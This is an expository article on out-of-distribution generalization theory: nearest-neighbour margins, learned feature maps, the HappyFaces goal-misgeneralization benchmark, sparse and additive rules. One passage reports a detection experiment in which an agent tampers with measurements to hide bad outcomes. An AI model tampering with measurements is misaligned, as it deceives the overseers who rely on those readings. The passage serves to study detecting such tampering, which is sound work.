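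A wrong label on the nearest example does more damage in an unseen region than inside the support. Suppose 20% of the labels on the line are wrong at random. Under 1-NN, the A example closest to the gap decides the label of the gap's whole left half, so that whole half has a 20% chance of being labeled B. With $k = 11$, a majority vote among the eleven A examples at the edge decides the label of nearly all of that half, and the chance of a wrong majority is about 1.2%.

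Many classifiers that are accurate on the support don't copy the nearest example's label outside it. A histogram classifier divides the space into cells and takes a majority vote in each, so it has no meaningful answer in a cell that never receives data. Kernel classifiers let every training example vote, with a weight that falls with distance. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two of them on synthetic circles with 20% label noise. With exponentially falling weights, the classifier approached the best possible score of 80% even when it had to be right throughout the surrounding regions. Polynomial weights fall more slowly, so many distant examples can outvote a few near ones. The classifier that used them had good ordinary accuracy but did worse the further those regions extended.

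### How far apart are real classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured distances between classes in four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house-number digits from street photographs) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes in a large photograph collection). They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distance between two training images with different labels, the smallest distance between a test image and a training image with a different label, and the size of perturbation that researchers typically use to attack classifiers.

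| Dataset | Training to training | Test to training | Typical perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. All the distances are more than twice the typical perturbation. On CIFAR-10, half the margin is 0.106, so we could change every pixel of a training image by up to 27 of the 255 brightness steps and the changed image would still be closer to the original than to any training image of another class. The half-margin argument therefore applies to the training images for perturbations of this kind, which people agree do not change the label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness to small perturbations are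 compatible in principle.

We can conclude much less about novel inputs from these measurements. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues caution that they measured samples, while their theorem is about supports. The smallest distance between images with different labels can only shrink as the sample grows. It also isn't evidence that the classes are meaningful, because images with different labels would still be some distance apart even if we assigned the labels at random, provided no image occurred twice.

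Even ordinary test images often violate the right-side condition. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied 1-NN to raw pixels with the same kind of distance and mislabelled 21% of test images on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100. (Their table lists these figures as accuracy, but they treat them as error rates in the text, and 95% accuracy from raw pixels on CIFAR-100 would be implausible.) The measured margins between classes are wide, but the classes themselves are much wider: two CIFAR-10 images of the same class can be as much as 1.0 apart, the largest distance possible, while the closest images of different classes are 0.21 apart. A test image can therefore be far from every other class and even farther from the training examples of its own. All of these numbers depend on comparing raw pixels, and margins measured after a feature map can differ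 considerably.

Park and colleagues propose a stricter condition, *alignment*, which requires the largest distance within any class to be smaller than the smallest distance between classes. 1-NN is always right for inputs from aligned classes, because every training example of the correct class is closer than any example of another class. The classes on the line are aligned, since each is one unit wide and they are four units apart. 1-NN therefore labels every new draw from the source correctly, but if the true boundary is at 2, it mislabels a quarter of the inputs in the gap.

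## Which distance should be used, and can data choose it?

The results on nearest neighbours above assume a fixed distance, but changing the distance can change the label. Suppose a training example of class A is at (0, 0), one of class B is at (4, 3), and a new input is at (3, 0). The input is 3 away from A and $\sqrt{1+9} \approx 3.16$ away from B, so 1-NN labels it A. If we divide the second coordinate by 3, B moves to (4, 1). The input is still 3 away from A but only 1.41 away from B, so 1-NN now labels it B. Dividing by anything above about 1.06 has the same effect, so if the second coordinate is a weight, switching from pounds to kilograms is enough to change the label.

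We can't use the half-margin argument to choose a scale. If we divide the second coordinate by 3, A and B are 4.12 apart and the input lies within half that distance of B, so the argument supports B. If we multiply it by 3 instead, A and B are 9.85 apart and the input lies within half that distance of A, so the argument supports A. Both scales fit the two training examples perfectly, but the right-side condition can hold on only one of them.

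Rescaling is a simple feature map, so we can choose a distance by choosing a map. Some maps drop a coordinate, so inputs that differ only in that coordinate become identical.

### What a good feature map has to do

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, study when data can choose the map. The learner has a set $\Phi$ of candidate maps and a labelled source sample. It picks a map and runs k-NN on the source examples in the map's feature space. The best label is clear at every input, and regions with different best labels are some distance apart. Let $m_\phi$ be the margin between the source's class regions after applying a map $\phi$. Three properties matter:

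- A map is *source-preserving* if $m_\phi$ is positive and the lowest possible error on the source is the same as before.
- A map is *contracting* if every target input lands closer than $m_\phi/\Lambda$ to some source point, where $\Lambda$ is a fixed number greater than 2.
- A map is *Bayes-unifying* if a source point and a target input less than $m_\phi/2$ apart always have the same best label.

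We call a map with all three properties a good map. The central assumption is that $\Phi$ contains at least one good map. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this the Statistical IRM Assumption, after invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method for finding features on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment.

If we know a good map, k-NN with source labels alone approaches the lowest possible target error as the source sample grows. As before, $k$ must grow faster than $\log n$ but more slowly than $n$. The proof applies the half-margin argument in feature space:

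1. Let $x$ be a target input. Because the map is contracting, some source point $a$ is closer to $x$ than $m_\phi/\Lambda$. Because it is Bayes-unifying, $a$ has the same best label as $x$.
2. Every source point with a different best label is therefore more than $m_\phi/2$ from $x$.
3. Draw a ball around $a$ with radius $m_\phi(1/2 - 1/\Lambda)$. Every point in it is within $m_\phi/2$ of $x$, and so closer to $x$ than any point with a different best label. For $\Lambda = 3$, the radius is a sixth of the margin.
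4. The ball has positive source probability, so the number of source examples in it grows in proportion to $n$ and eventually exceeds $k$. From then on, all $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$ have the right best label, and the majority vote averages out the noise in their actual labels.

The theorem applies even when the target lies entirely outside the source support in the original input space, where the weight ratio is zero and the discrepancy may be at its maximum. It only requires the two distributions to be close after the map. But it assumes a good map is already available, and finding one is the harder part.

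### When data can choose the map

Bhattacharjee and colleagues illustrate the problem with points in a plane and two candidate maps, one that keeps only the horizontal coordinate and one that keeps only the vertical. The table gives a numerical version of their example, in which all inputs cluster tightly around the listed points.

| Source A | Source B | Target inputs | Horizontal coordinate only | Vertical coordinate only | Data needed |
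|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (4,0) | (0,4), (4,4) | (20,0), (20,4) | mixes the source classes | separates the source classes | source labels |
| (0,0) | (4,4) | (20,0), (20,4) | separates the source classes, target 16 away | separates the source classes, target on top of source | source labels and unlabelled target inputs |
| (0,0) | (4,4) | (0,4), (4,0) | separates the source classes, target on top of source | separates the source classes, target on top of source | source labels and some target labels |

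In the first row, the source labels rule out the horizontal coordinate, because each horizontal position in the source has as many A examples as B examples. Since we assumed that one of the two maps is good, it must be the vertical one, and (20, 0) gets the label A. But if the true label at (20, 0) is B, neither map is good, and we couldn't discover this from any amount of source data.

In general, source labels suffice if every source-preserving map in $\Phi$ is good and $\Phi$ is not too complex. The learning rule splits the source sample between its steps. It first keeps the maps under which k-NN has low error on held-out source examples. It then picks the one with the widest estimated margin and runs k-NN in that feature space with fresh source examples.

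A matching hardness result applies when $\Phi$ also contains a source-preserving map that isn't good. Any learner that succeeds on such a problem from source data alone must fail on another problem whose source distribution is as close to the original as we like, even though $\Phi$ still contains a good map for it. On that second problem, for arbitrarily large samples, the learner's target error exceeds the lowest possible error by more than a quarter, with probability at least a quarter.

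In the second row of the table, both coordinates separate the source classes, so a learner with only source labels has to guess which one to use. Suppose it picks the vertical coordinate, which is right for targets at (20, 0) and (20, 4). With the same source, the targets could instead have been at (0, 20) and (4, 20), where the horizontal coordinate is the good map. The learner would then label both clusters B, because class B's vertical position, 4, is the closest to 20, and it would be wrong on half of the inputs.

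Unlabelled target inputs solve this problem. They are at horizontal position 20, far more than half a margin from the source positions 0 and 4, so the learner can rule out the horizontal coordinate. The choice of map affects the label of (20, 0). Ordinary 1-NN on both coordinates labels it B, because it is 16.5 from the B examples and 20 from the A examples, while using only the vertical coordinate gives the label A.

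Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that source labels and unlabelled target inputs suffice if $\Phi$ has limited complexity and every map in it that is both source-preserving and contracting is good. They also prove that if some map in $\Phi$ has these two properties but isn't good, then for every learner the target can be relabelled, without changing the source, so that the learner fails. $\Phi$ still contains a good map for the relabelled target, but for arbitrarily large source and target samples, the learner's error exceeds the lowest possible error by a fixed amount with at least some fixed probability.

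In the third row, for example, the horizontal coordinate gives (0, 4) the label A and (4, 0) the label B, while the vertical coordinate gives the opposite labels. Both maps pass every test that doesn't use target labels, so the learner can't choose between them without those labels, as with the earlier rules $f$ and $g$.

Unlabelled inputs help in the second row only because we assume that a map is available that both brings the target close to the source and gets the labels right.

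A larger set $\Phi$ is more likely to contain a good map, but also more likely to contain a bad map that passes all the tests. A very flexible set, such as all large neural networks, will usually contain maps that move the target inputs onto either source class, and unlabelled data cannot rule these maps out.

The two positive theorems are also asymptotic. They guarantee that some sample size is sufficient, but that size depends on the unknown distributions and the theorems don't give a formula for it, so nobody can use them to check whether a particular sample is large enough.

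### How many target labels does it take?

When target labels are necessary, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use all of them to choose the map. For each map in $\Phi$, the learner trains k-NN on the source and counts its errors on the labelled target inputs. It then keeps the map with the fewest errors. In the third row of the table, a single target label is enough.

For larger sets of maps, the number of labels depends on how many different k-NN classifiers the maps can produce. k-NN uses distances only to compare them, so each map matters only through its answers to questions of the form "is $x_1$ at least as far from $x_2$ as $x_3$ is from $x_4$?" The *distance dimension* $\partial(\Phi)$ is the largest number of such questions for which the maps in $\Phi$ can produce every combination of yes and no answers. (In the language of learning theory, it is the VC dimension of these comparisons.)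 If $\Phi$ contains a good map and the source sample is large enough, a number of target labels of order

$$\frac{\partial(\Phi)\,\log\!\big(n + \partial(\Phi)\big) + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

is enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible target error with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of source examples. It appears in the formula because k-NN can produce more different labellings when it has more examples to copy from, but its effect is only logarithmic.

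Selecting $K$ of $D$ coordinates has a distance dimension of at most $K \log D$, which is about 116 for ten of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. For linear maps the bound is $D^2$, or about 9.4 million for the same images, so the theorem has little practical use there.

Choosing a map can take few labels. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate maps, the labels are noiseless, and one of the maps leads to no target errors. A map with a target error above 5% labels 240 target inputs correctly with probability below $0.95^{240}$, which is about 0.0000045. The chance that any such map among the 10,000 does so is therefore below 5%. Learning the target classifier from scratch can take many more labels. For nonparametric methods in $d$ dimensions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a worst-case error that falls no faster than about $m^{-1/(1+d)}$, where $m$ is the number of target labels. In ten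 dimensions, halving that error takes about two thousand times as many labels. Under the theorem above, it takes about four times as many, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### HappyFaces

HappyFaces, an image benchmark from 2022, has the same structure as the third row of the table. Aligned AI introduced it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* to study systems that learn the wrong goal from ambiguous training data. Each image shows a smiling or non-smiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always come with "HAPPY" and non-smiling faces with "SAD", so a classifier could learn to recognise the expression or to read the word. The unlabelled images include all four combinations.

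An algorithm has to produce two classifiers from these data, one that uses the expression and one that uses the word. A person then chooses between them by labelling an image on which the classifiers disagree, such as a smiling face with the word "SAD". Aligned AI points out that this label is more useful than an ordinary one because it determines which rule the algorithm should use for all images.

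The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations. Two classifiers that both read the word perfectly would score 0.75, since one would be right on every image and the other on half. The difficulty depends on the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled images in which the face and the word conflict. Aligned AI's best reported results were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%.

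In the comments under the post, someone asked how to stop participants from cropping the images so that one classifier sees only the face and the other only the word. The reply was that this would be cheating, because it uses the participants' own knowledge of the features. Cropping corresponds exactly to keeping one of the two coordinates in the table. Another commenter answered that someone buying a safety system would want its engineers to use such knowledge. The theorems support this view for practical purposes, since they require someone to supply a set $\Phi$ that contains a good map.

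Two other methods from 2022, DivDis (*Diversify and Disambiguate*) and D-BAT (*Agree to Disagree*), similarly train several classifiers that agree on the labelled source data but differ on unlabelled inputs. DivDis pushes their predictions towards statistical independence, while D-BAT pushes them to disagree as much as possible. Both choices involve a guess about the target. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) later found that such methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data.

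Members of Aligned AI and academic co-authors returned to the problem in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). They train classifiers to disagree more confidently on the inputs where they already disagree most, without encouraging disagreement elsewhere. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate. On six datasets with artificially varied mix rates, DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%. ACE with a lower bound of 10% beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10%, but lost accuracy as the mix rate rose. With a lower bound of 50%, it beat the others at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that.

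Daniels and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a set of photographs of water birds and land birds in which the background usually, but not always, matches the bird. Ordinary training reached 84.7% accuracy on average and 51.1% on the hardest combination of bird and background, while ACE with a lower bound of 50% reached 92.8% and 70.9%. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers can also learn to disagree because of irrelevant features, in which case neither may be the one we want.

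Background knowledge can sometimes replace the target label. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on a task in which language models must distinguish good outcomes from bad ones that an agent has hidden by tampering with the measurements. On the trusted training data, "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" always agree. The agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so whenever the two disagree, the outcome is bad. This is enough to identify the right classifier without any labels from the untrusted data. The best existing method outperformed ACE on two datasets, though ACE came close on one and beat the baselines on the other.

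### What makes pretrained features suit k-NN

In practice, people usually run k-NN on the features of an already trained neural network, often one trained on another task, rather than search through a set of maps for one that suits k-NN. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues, 2020) studies which features work well for this, assuming that training and test inputs come from the same distribution.

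Their bound depends on how well some function $g$ of the features can recover $\eta(x)$, the probability that the label is 1. Let $\ell$ be the mean squared error of this recovery, $L_g$ the Lipschitz constant of $g$, and $d$ the number of features. The error of k-NN on the features then exceeds the lowest possible error on the raw inputs by at most the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \;+\; L_g\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d} +\; \ell^{1/4}.$$

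The first term comes from noise in the vote of $k$ neighbours. The second comes from the distance to those neighbours, and is small if the label probability changes slowly across feature space. The last comes from information the map destroys, and doesn't shrink with more data. With unlimited data we would therefore be better off without a lossy map, but Rimanic and colleagues found that on real samples the benefits of a map far outweigh this loss.

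Judging by the second term, the benefit probably comes less from having fewer dimensions than from lowering $L_g$. With $k = 10$ and $n = 50{,}000$, the factor $(k/n)^{1/d}$ is 0.997 for 3,072 raw pixel values and 0.875 for 64 features. Reducing the dimension this much lowers the term by only about an eighth, while halving $L_g$ halves it. The bound leaves out constant factors, so these numbers are only a guide, but they are consistent with the experiments. On a set of Yelp reviews, maps with the same number of features led to very different 1-NN errors.

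The accuracy of a simple classifier on the same features is a better predictor of k-NN's accuracy, but it doesn't measure how smoothly the label probabilities change. Rimanic and colleagues found maps on which logistic regression was about equally accurate but k-NN's accuracy differed. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and its Lipschitz constant is at most a quarter of the length of its weight vector $w$. If two maps allow equally good recovery of the label probabilities, k-NN will probably do better on the one with the shorter $w$, because the predicted probability changes more gradually and an input has to move further in feature space before its label changes. Rimanic and colleagues tested 30 maps on six image and text datasets and found that both the recovery error and the smoothness affected k-NN's performance.

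A map that suits the source may still be bad for the target. In one of their examples, the map records only whether a point is inside or outside a circle. On the source, one class is inside and the other outside, so the map loses no information about the class. On the target, the circle contains parts of both classes, and no classifier can separate them after the map is applied. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They prove that if the divergence between source and target is at most $\varepsilon^2/(8 \ln 2)$, a map's loss of information grows by at most $\varepsilon$ from source to target. But if a share $\Delta$ of target inputs is unseen, this condition requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least $\sqrt{8\Delta}$, which exceeds one half once about 3% of target inputs are unseen. The theorem then guarantees nothing for two labels, because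 the lowest possible error is never more than one half.

### Circular coordinates

A map can bring a distant unseen region exactly onto the training data. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict $\sin x$ from examples with $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, then tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. With $x$ itself as the input, the network's average error in the new range was 156% of the average size of the correct values. With the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ as the input, the same architecture had an error of 0.3%. Both versions had an error of 0.3% in the training range.

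The pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ gives the position of a point on a circle. As $x$ increases from $\pi$ to $3\pi$, the point goes around the same circle that it covered during training, so every new input maps to the same point as an input from the training range. The map contracts the distance between these two inputs to zero, which turns extrapolation into interpolation. The error of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, fell from 226% to 0.1% with the same change of input, although its weights stayed fixed.

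Because $\sin x$ is also the answer, the map arguably gives it away. Another experiment by Aguilar and colleagues avoids this problem. The task is to label each position in a sequence with one of 256 labels, which repeat after $P$ positions but are otherwise random. Aguilar and colleagues trained three architectures on four repetitions and tested them on the next two. The average error was at most about 0.2% with circular coordinates of period $P$, compared with 5.5% to 99% with other position encodings and 99.6% for random guessing. The circular coordinates contain only the period and none of the labels.

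The circular map is good only if the truth is periodic. Aguilar and colleagues also considered a polynomial that stays within about 1% of $\sin x$ in the training range and then diverges from it. If that polynomial is the truth, the circular map leads to an error of almost 100% in the new range. They prove a limit on how well data from the training range can distinguish two such candidates. If the candidates differ there by 0.01 (root mean square) and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then with 10,000 examples no test can guarantee being right more than 69% of the time, whichever candidate is true. More examples help, because the candidates differ slightly even inside the training range.

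Labelled data from just beyond the training range can help much more, because the candidates' predictions start to differ there. Aguilar and colleagues let a learner choose between circular coordinates, two polynomial maps and the raw input for data from $\sin x$. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds out random parts of the training data, picked the circular map in 81% of trials. Validation on a strip just outside the training range picked it in every trial. However, this strip can't detect a rule like grue, which matches the usual rule near the boundary and changes further out.

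A partly correct map can be worse than none. In another periodic task, with four interacting inputs, Aguilar and colleagues found that applying the correct circular map to only some of the inputs raised the error on new data from 0.35 without any map to between 0.50 and 0.60. When they mapped every input but got the frequency wrong by 10%, the error on new data was about thirty times that of the exact map. The error on familiar data was slightly lower than with the exact map, so choosing between the two by that error would have meant choosing the wrong map.

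Bringing the target closer to the source also doesn't help unless it comes close enough. For example, taking logarithms of both the input and the output turns the curve $y = x^2$ into a straight line. Training inputs between 1 and 2 then lie between 0 and 0.69, while new inputs between 2 and 10 lie between 0.69 and 2.30, still outside the training range. A fitted straight line had an error of 3.2% on these new inputs. TabPFN had an error of 85% because its predictions stayed within the range of the training outputs. k-NN would have the same problem, since it only copies or averages known values.

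For photographs, no formula maps a new region exactly onto the old one, but knowing how the images are produced can help reduce the distance between them. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in images of stained tissue from three hospitals. The network gave a random tumour image a higher score than a random normal image 99.8% of the time on images from the training hospitals, but only 75.4% of the time on images from another hospital, which stains its samples differently. They then used a physical model of how dyes absorb light to re-render every image as if it had the same stain. This reduced the distance between the new hospital's colours and the training colours from 3.0 to 0.4 standard deviations and raised the new hospital's rate to 98.4%. Simply standardising the colour channels of each image worked about as well, while a random transformation of the colours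 lowered the rate to 63.1%.

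## When can a classifier be right far from all its training examples?

The guarantees for nearest neighbours and feature maps all require the new input to be close to a training example, at least after the map is applied. Assumptions about the form of the true rule can sometimes make this closeness unnecessary. For example, if the correct label depends on only a few features, an input can be arbitrarily far from the training examples in the other features without becoming harder to label.

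### Rules that use few features

Suppose each input has $n$ features. A rule is *k-sparse* if it uses at most $k$ of them. Let $f$ be the true rule and $h$ the rule that the learner picks, both $k$-sparse, and let $A$ be the set of features that at least one of them uses. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the rules allowed on any fixed choice of $k$ features, which is the largest number of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way. Aaronson and colleagues prove that a source sample of order

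$$\frac{d + k \log n}{\epsilon}$$

is enough, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, every $k$-sparse rule that fits such a sample has a target error of at most $\epsilon$, provided the features in $A$ have the same joint distribution in source and target. All other features may change in any way.

The proof is short. Since $f$ and $h$ ignore everything outside $A$, the features in $A$ determine whether the two rules disagree on an input. Those features have the same distribution in source and target, so the rules disagree equally often in both. The standard theorem for a single distribution keeps the source disagreement below $\epsilon$, so the target disagreement is also below $\epsilon$. The term $k \log n$ comes from having to search for the relevant features, and it is small. For ten of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image it is about 80, and doubling $n$ adds only 7.

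A sparse rule can be right where 1-NN is wrong. Suppose the first feature is always 0 in class A and 4 in class B, while the second varies between 0 and 10 in both classes. In one sample, the examples with the highest second feature are (0, 9) in class A and (4, 10) in class B. A new input at (0, 1000) is 991 away from the A example and 990.01 away from the B example, so 1-NN labels it B. A learner that considers only thresholds on a single feature labels it A, because it has to use the first feature when no threshold on the second separates the classes.

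The source and target must match on the features of the learned rule as well as those of the true rule, because the learned rule may use a feature that was constant in training, as the XOR rule does with the red pixel. Requiring $k = 1$ excludes XOR rules but doesn't solve the problem in general. In HappyFaces, the expression and the written word are each a single feature that predicts the training labels perfectly. Even if half the faces smile and half the words are "HAPPY" in both source and target, the joint distribution differs, because the face and the word always agree in the labelled source images and sometimes conflict in the target images. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a learner that uses the word when the true rule uses the face.

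We can check part of the condition. After training, we know which features $h$ uses, and we can use unlabelled target inputs to see whether those features have shifted. But we don't know which features $f$ uses, or whether $f$ is sparse.

Aaronson and colleagues also relax the condition. If the weight ratio on the features in $A$ is at least $r$, the required sample grows by a factor of about $1/r$. If no sparse rule is perfect, the target error is at most $(\mathrm{opt} + \lambda)/r + \epsilon$, where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest source error of any sparse rule and $\lambda$ is the joint error from domain adaptation theory. With $\mathrm{opt} = 2\%$, $\lambda = 5\%$ and $r = 1/2$, the bound is 14% plus $\epsilon$. This error bound requires a larger sample, which grows with $1/(r\epsilon)^2$.

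### Rules that use few directions

Sparsity depends on how we describe the input. If we rotate the axes so that each new feature is a weighted sum of all the old ones, a rule that used one feature may now use all of them. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to *subspace juntas*, which are rules that use only $k$ weighted sums of the features. Such a rule has the form $f(x) = g(Wx)$, where $W$ is a matrix with $k$ rows. The rows of $W$ for the true rule and the learned rule together span a subspace, and source and target must match after projection onto it. They may differ arbitrarily in directions perpendicular to the subspace.

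This protection against rotation requires many more examples, because there are infinitely many subspaces to search. The VC dimension can be infinite even when only one function $g$ is allowed. If $g$ is 1 for numbers whose integer part is odd and 0 otherwise, we can produce any labelling of suitably spaced points by choosing the direction of $W$. Aaronson and colleagues get a finite bound when $g$ combines a fixed number of polynomial inequalities, but its main term is of order $kn$ instead of $k \log n$. For ten weighted sums of 3,072 pixel values, $kn$ is 30,720 and $k \log n$ is about 80. They show that any such bound must grow in proportion to $n$.

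### Incomes in California and Texas

To test whether sparsity helps on real data, Aaronson and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using 2024 census survey data from California, and tested them on Texas. They kept people in the 30 most common occupations, about 81,000 in California and 59,000 in Texas, and described each person by 711 columns of data. Only 287 of these belong to the standard feature set for the task. They used logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. By varying the strength of the penalty, they produced models that used between 8 and 702 columns. The accuracies below weight both classes equally and are averaged over five random splits.

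| Columns used | Held-out Californians | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Beyond 102 columns, adding more hardly changes accuracy in California but lowers it by more than nine points in Texas, a drop that was almost undetectable from held-out data in California, the source state. The models with more columns also used ones whose distributions differed more between the two states, as we would expect from the theorem.

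Aaronson and colleagues describe this as an association, not a test of the theorem. They compared the columns one at a time, whereas the theorem requires the joint distribution to match, and nobody knows which columns the true rule uses. The number of columns also can't be the whole explanation. Their two weakest penalties gave models with 701 and 702 columns, yet one was 79.0% accurate in Texas and the other 77.3%. A weaker penalty also allows larger weights, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

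### Who supplies the features?

These theorems assume the right features, and Aaronson and colleagues state this as a premise. The subspace version does not depend on one particular set of axes, but this covers only linear changes of description. A nonlinear change, like the one that makes "grue" a basic word, can still turn a sparse rule into a complicated one, or vice versa.

The objection matters most for raw data such as photographs. No small set of pixels determines whether a picture shows a cat, and probably no small set of weighted sums of pixels does either. A sparse rule for cats would use features like whiskers and ears, which a person or a trained network must first supply. Those features must also be correct on the new inputs, and a network that detects whiskers may itself be wrong on inputs far from its training examples.

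### Shifts that touch many dimensions or few

In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables generate each input as $x = g(c, s)$. The variable $c$ determines the label, and $s$ covers things that don't affect it, such as camera angle, lighting or background. The learner isn't given features, only labelled source examples and as few as one unlabelled target input. The target's $c$ occurs in the source, but its $s$ does not. If the learner can recover $c$, it can copy the label of source examples with the same $c$.

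A new camera angle can change every pixel. For such a *dense* shift, the theorem assumes that:

- $c$ takes finitely many values, such as one per class.
- $g$ is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- The source inputs form a closed and bounded set, and the density of $s$ is continuous over its source range.
- The new $s$ lies no further from its source range than $D/(2J)$.

$D$ is the smallest distance, at the edge of the source range, between inputs with the correct $c$ and those with any other $c$. $J$ bounds how fast the input changes when the hidden variables change. If $D = 4$ and $J = 2$, then $s$ can move up to 1 beyond its source range, because that moves the input by at most 2, which is half of $D$. This is essentially the half-margin argument. The right-side condition now follows from the assumption that $s$ doesn't affect the label, but the input still can't move far.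 Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may be too strict, because $J$ reflects the fastest change anywhere, even if $g$ changes slowly in the region that matters.

A new background changes only some of the pixels. For such a *sparse* shift, the theorem sets no limit on distance, so a cow on the moon is as recognisable as a cow on a beach. The theorem has three other requirements. First, the pixels that $s$ doesn't affect must be enough to identify $c$, which fails if a scratch turns a 7 into a 1. Second, $s$ must either affect no more pixels than it has dimensions, or affect none of the pixels that $c$ affects. Third, the unaffected pixels must depend on one another, meaning that $g$ can't generate them as two independent parts. This dependence lets the learner find the unaffected region, which may be in a different place in each image.

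Kong and colleagues tested a method based on these theorems on synthetic data with two classes and 10,000 source examples. They did 50 runs at each distance, with one target input per run. Under dense shifts, the method was right 78% of the time at the shortest distance and 69% to 72% at the longer ones. Under sparse shifts, it was right 70% to 76% of the time. A model trained only on the source data was right 45% to 59% of the time. The method clearly helps, but with 50 runs, each figure has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the results don't show the predicted difference between dense and sparse shifts.

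Kong and colleagues added noise at ten levels of severity to regions of various sizes in CIFAR-10 images, then measured the errors of a network that adapts itself to unlabelled test images. The error rose steeply with severity when the noise covered a large region, but stayed almost constant when it covered a small one. The test images were corrupted copies of familiar images, though, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where the object itself looks new.

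The theory also suggests pulling a target input towards a familiar value of $c$. As a rough substitute, Kong and colleagues added steps that make a network's predictions on test images more confident. Two such steps raised an existing adaptation method's accuracy on corrupted photographs in 100 classes from 59.1% to 65.1%.

The central assumption of both theorems is that the new $s$ doesn't change the label and that $c$ is familiar, but source data can't confirm this. For example, neither theorem applies if the new background comes with an unfamiliar breed of cow.

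### Combinations that training never showed

An input can also be new because it combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way. *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts lightning storms from the weather. The model is trained on cities on the west coast of the United States, where the rainy season is cold, and then used on the east coast. Both coasts have a similar range of temperatures, but the combination of warm and wet may be new to the model.

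They assume that the true function is *additive*, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ can be any functions. Suppose the storm score is 5 on cold wet days, 1 on cold dry days and 3 on warm dry days. Warmth then adds 2, so the score on warm wet days must be 7, however far those days are from the training examples.

This works only if the seen combinations link the feature values. Suppose the source contains only cold wet days and warm dry days. We could add 10 to the contribution of "cold" and subtract 10 from that of "wet" without changing any score in the source, but the score on warm wet days would fall by 10. Dong and Ma call such a source *clusterable*, because its feature values split into groups that never mix. Their theorem for discrete features requires a source that isn't clusterable and that contains every feature value found in the target. With ten values for each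 of two features, the scores on 19 well-chosen combinations can determine those on the other 81.

When combinations are only weakly linked, a small average error on the source can become a large error on the target. In the storm example, suppose cold dry days make up 1% of the source. A model with a mean squared error of 0.01 on the source could be wrong by 1 on those days. The predicted score on warm wet days depends on the cold dry score, so it could also be wrong by 1, which would make its squared error a hundred times the source average. Dong and Ma's theorem bounds this growth in terms of how strongly the combinations are linked and how much more common each feature value is in the target than in the source.

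For continuous features, they assume that each feature has the same distribution in the source and the target, that every pair of features is jointly Gaussian, and that no feature is a linear function of the others. They call their assumptions "stylized", but some restriction on the function is necessary. If the target extends beyond the support of the source, and a mild further condition holds, even two-layer neural networks can agree perfectly on the source and differ greatly on the target.

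*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) combines additivity with closeness. It considers additive functions whose components are Lipschitz, so the uncertainty depends on the distance in each feature separately. If training examples lie only along the two axes, from 0 to 10, the point (10, 10) is 10 away from the nearest one, but both of its coordinates occur in the training data, so its distance in each feature is zero.

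The method fails when features interact. If the true rule is XOR, the values at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) are 0, 1 and 1. An additive function fitted to them predicts 2 at (1, 1), where the correct value is 0. The problem can't be detected from those three examples, because an additive function can fit any values at those points. Each seen combination beyond the minimum needed to link the values tests additivity. In a ten-by-ten grid the minimum is 19, so 50 seen combinations provide 31 tests. But even if the true rule passes them all, it may have an interaction that occurs only in unseen combinations.

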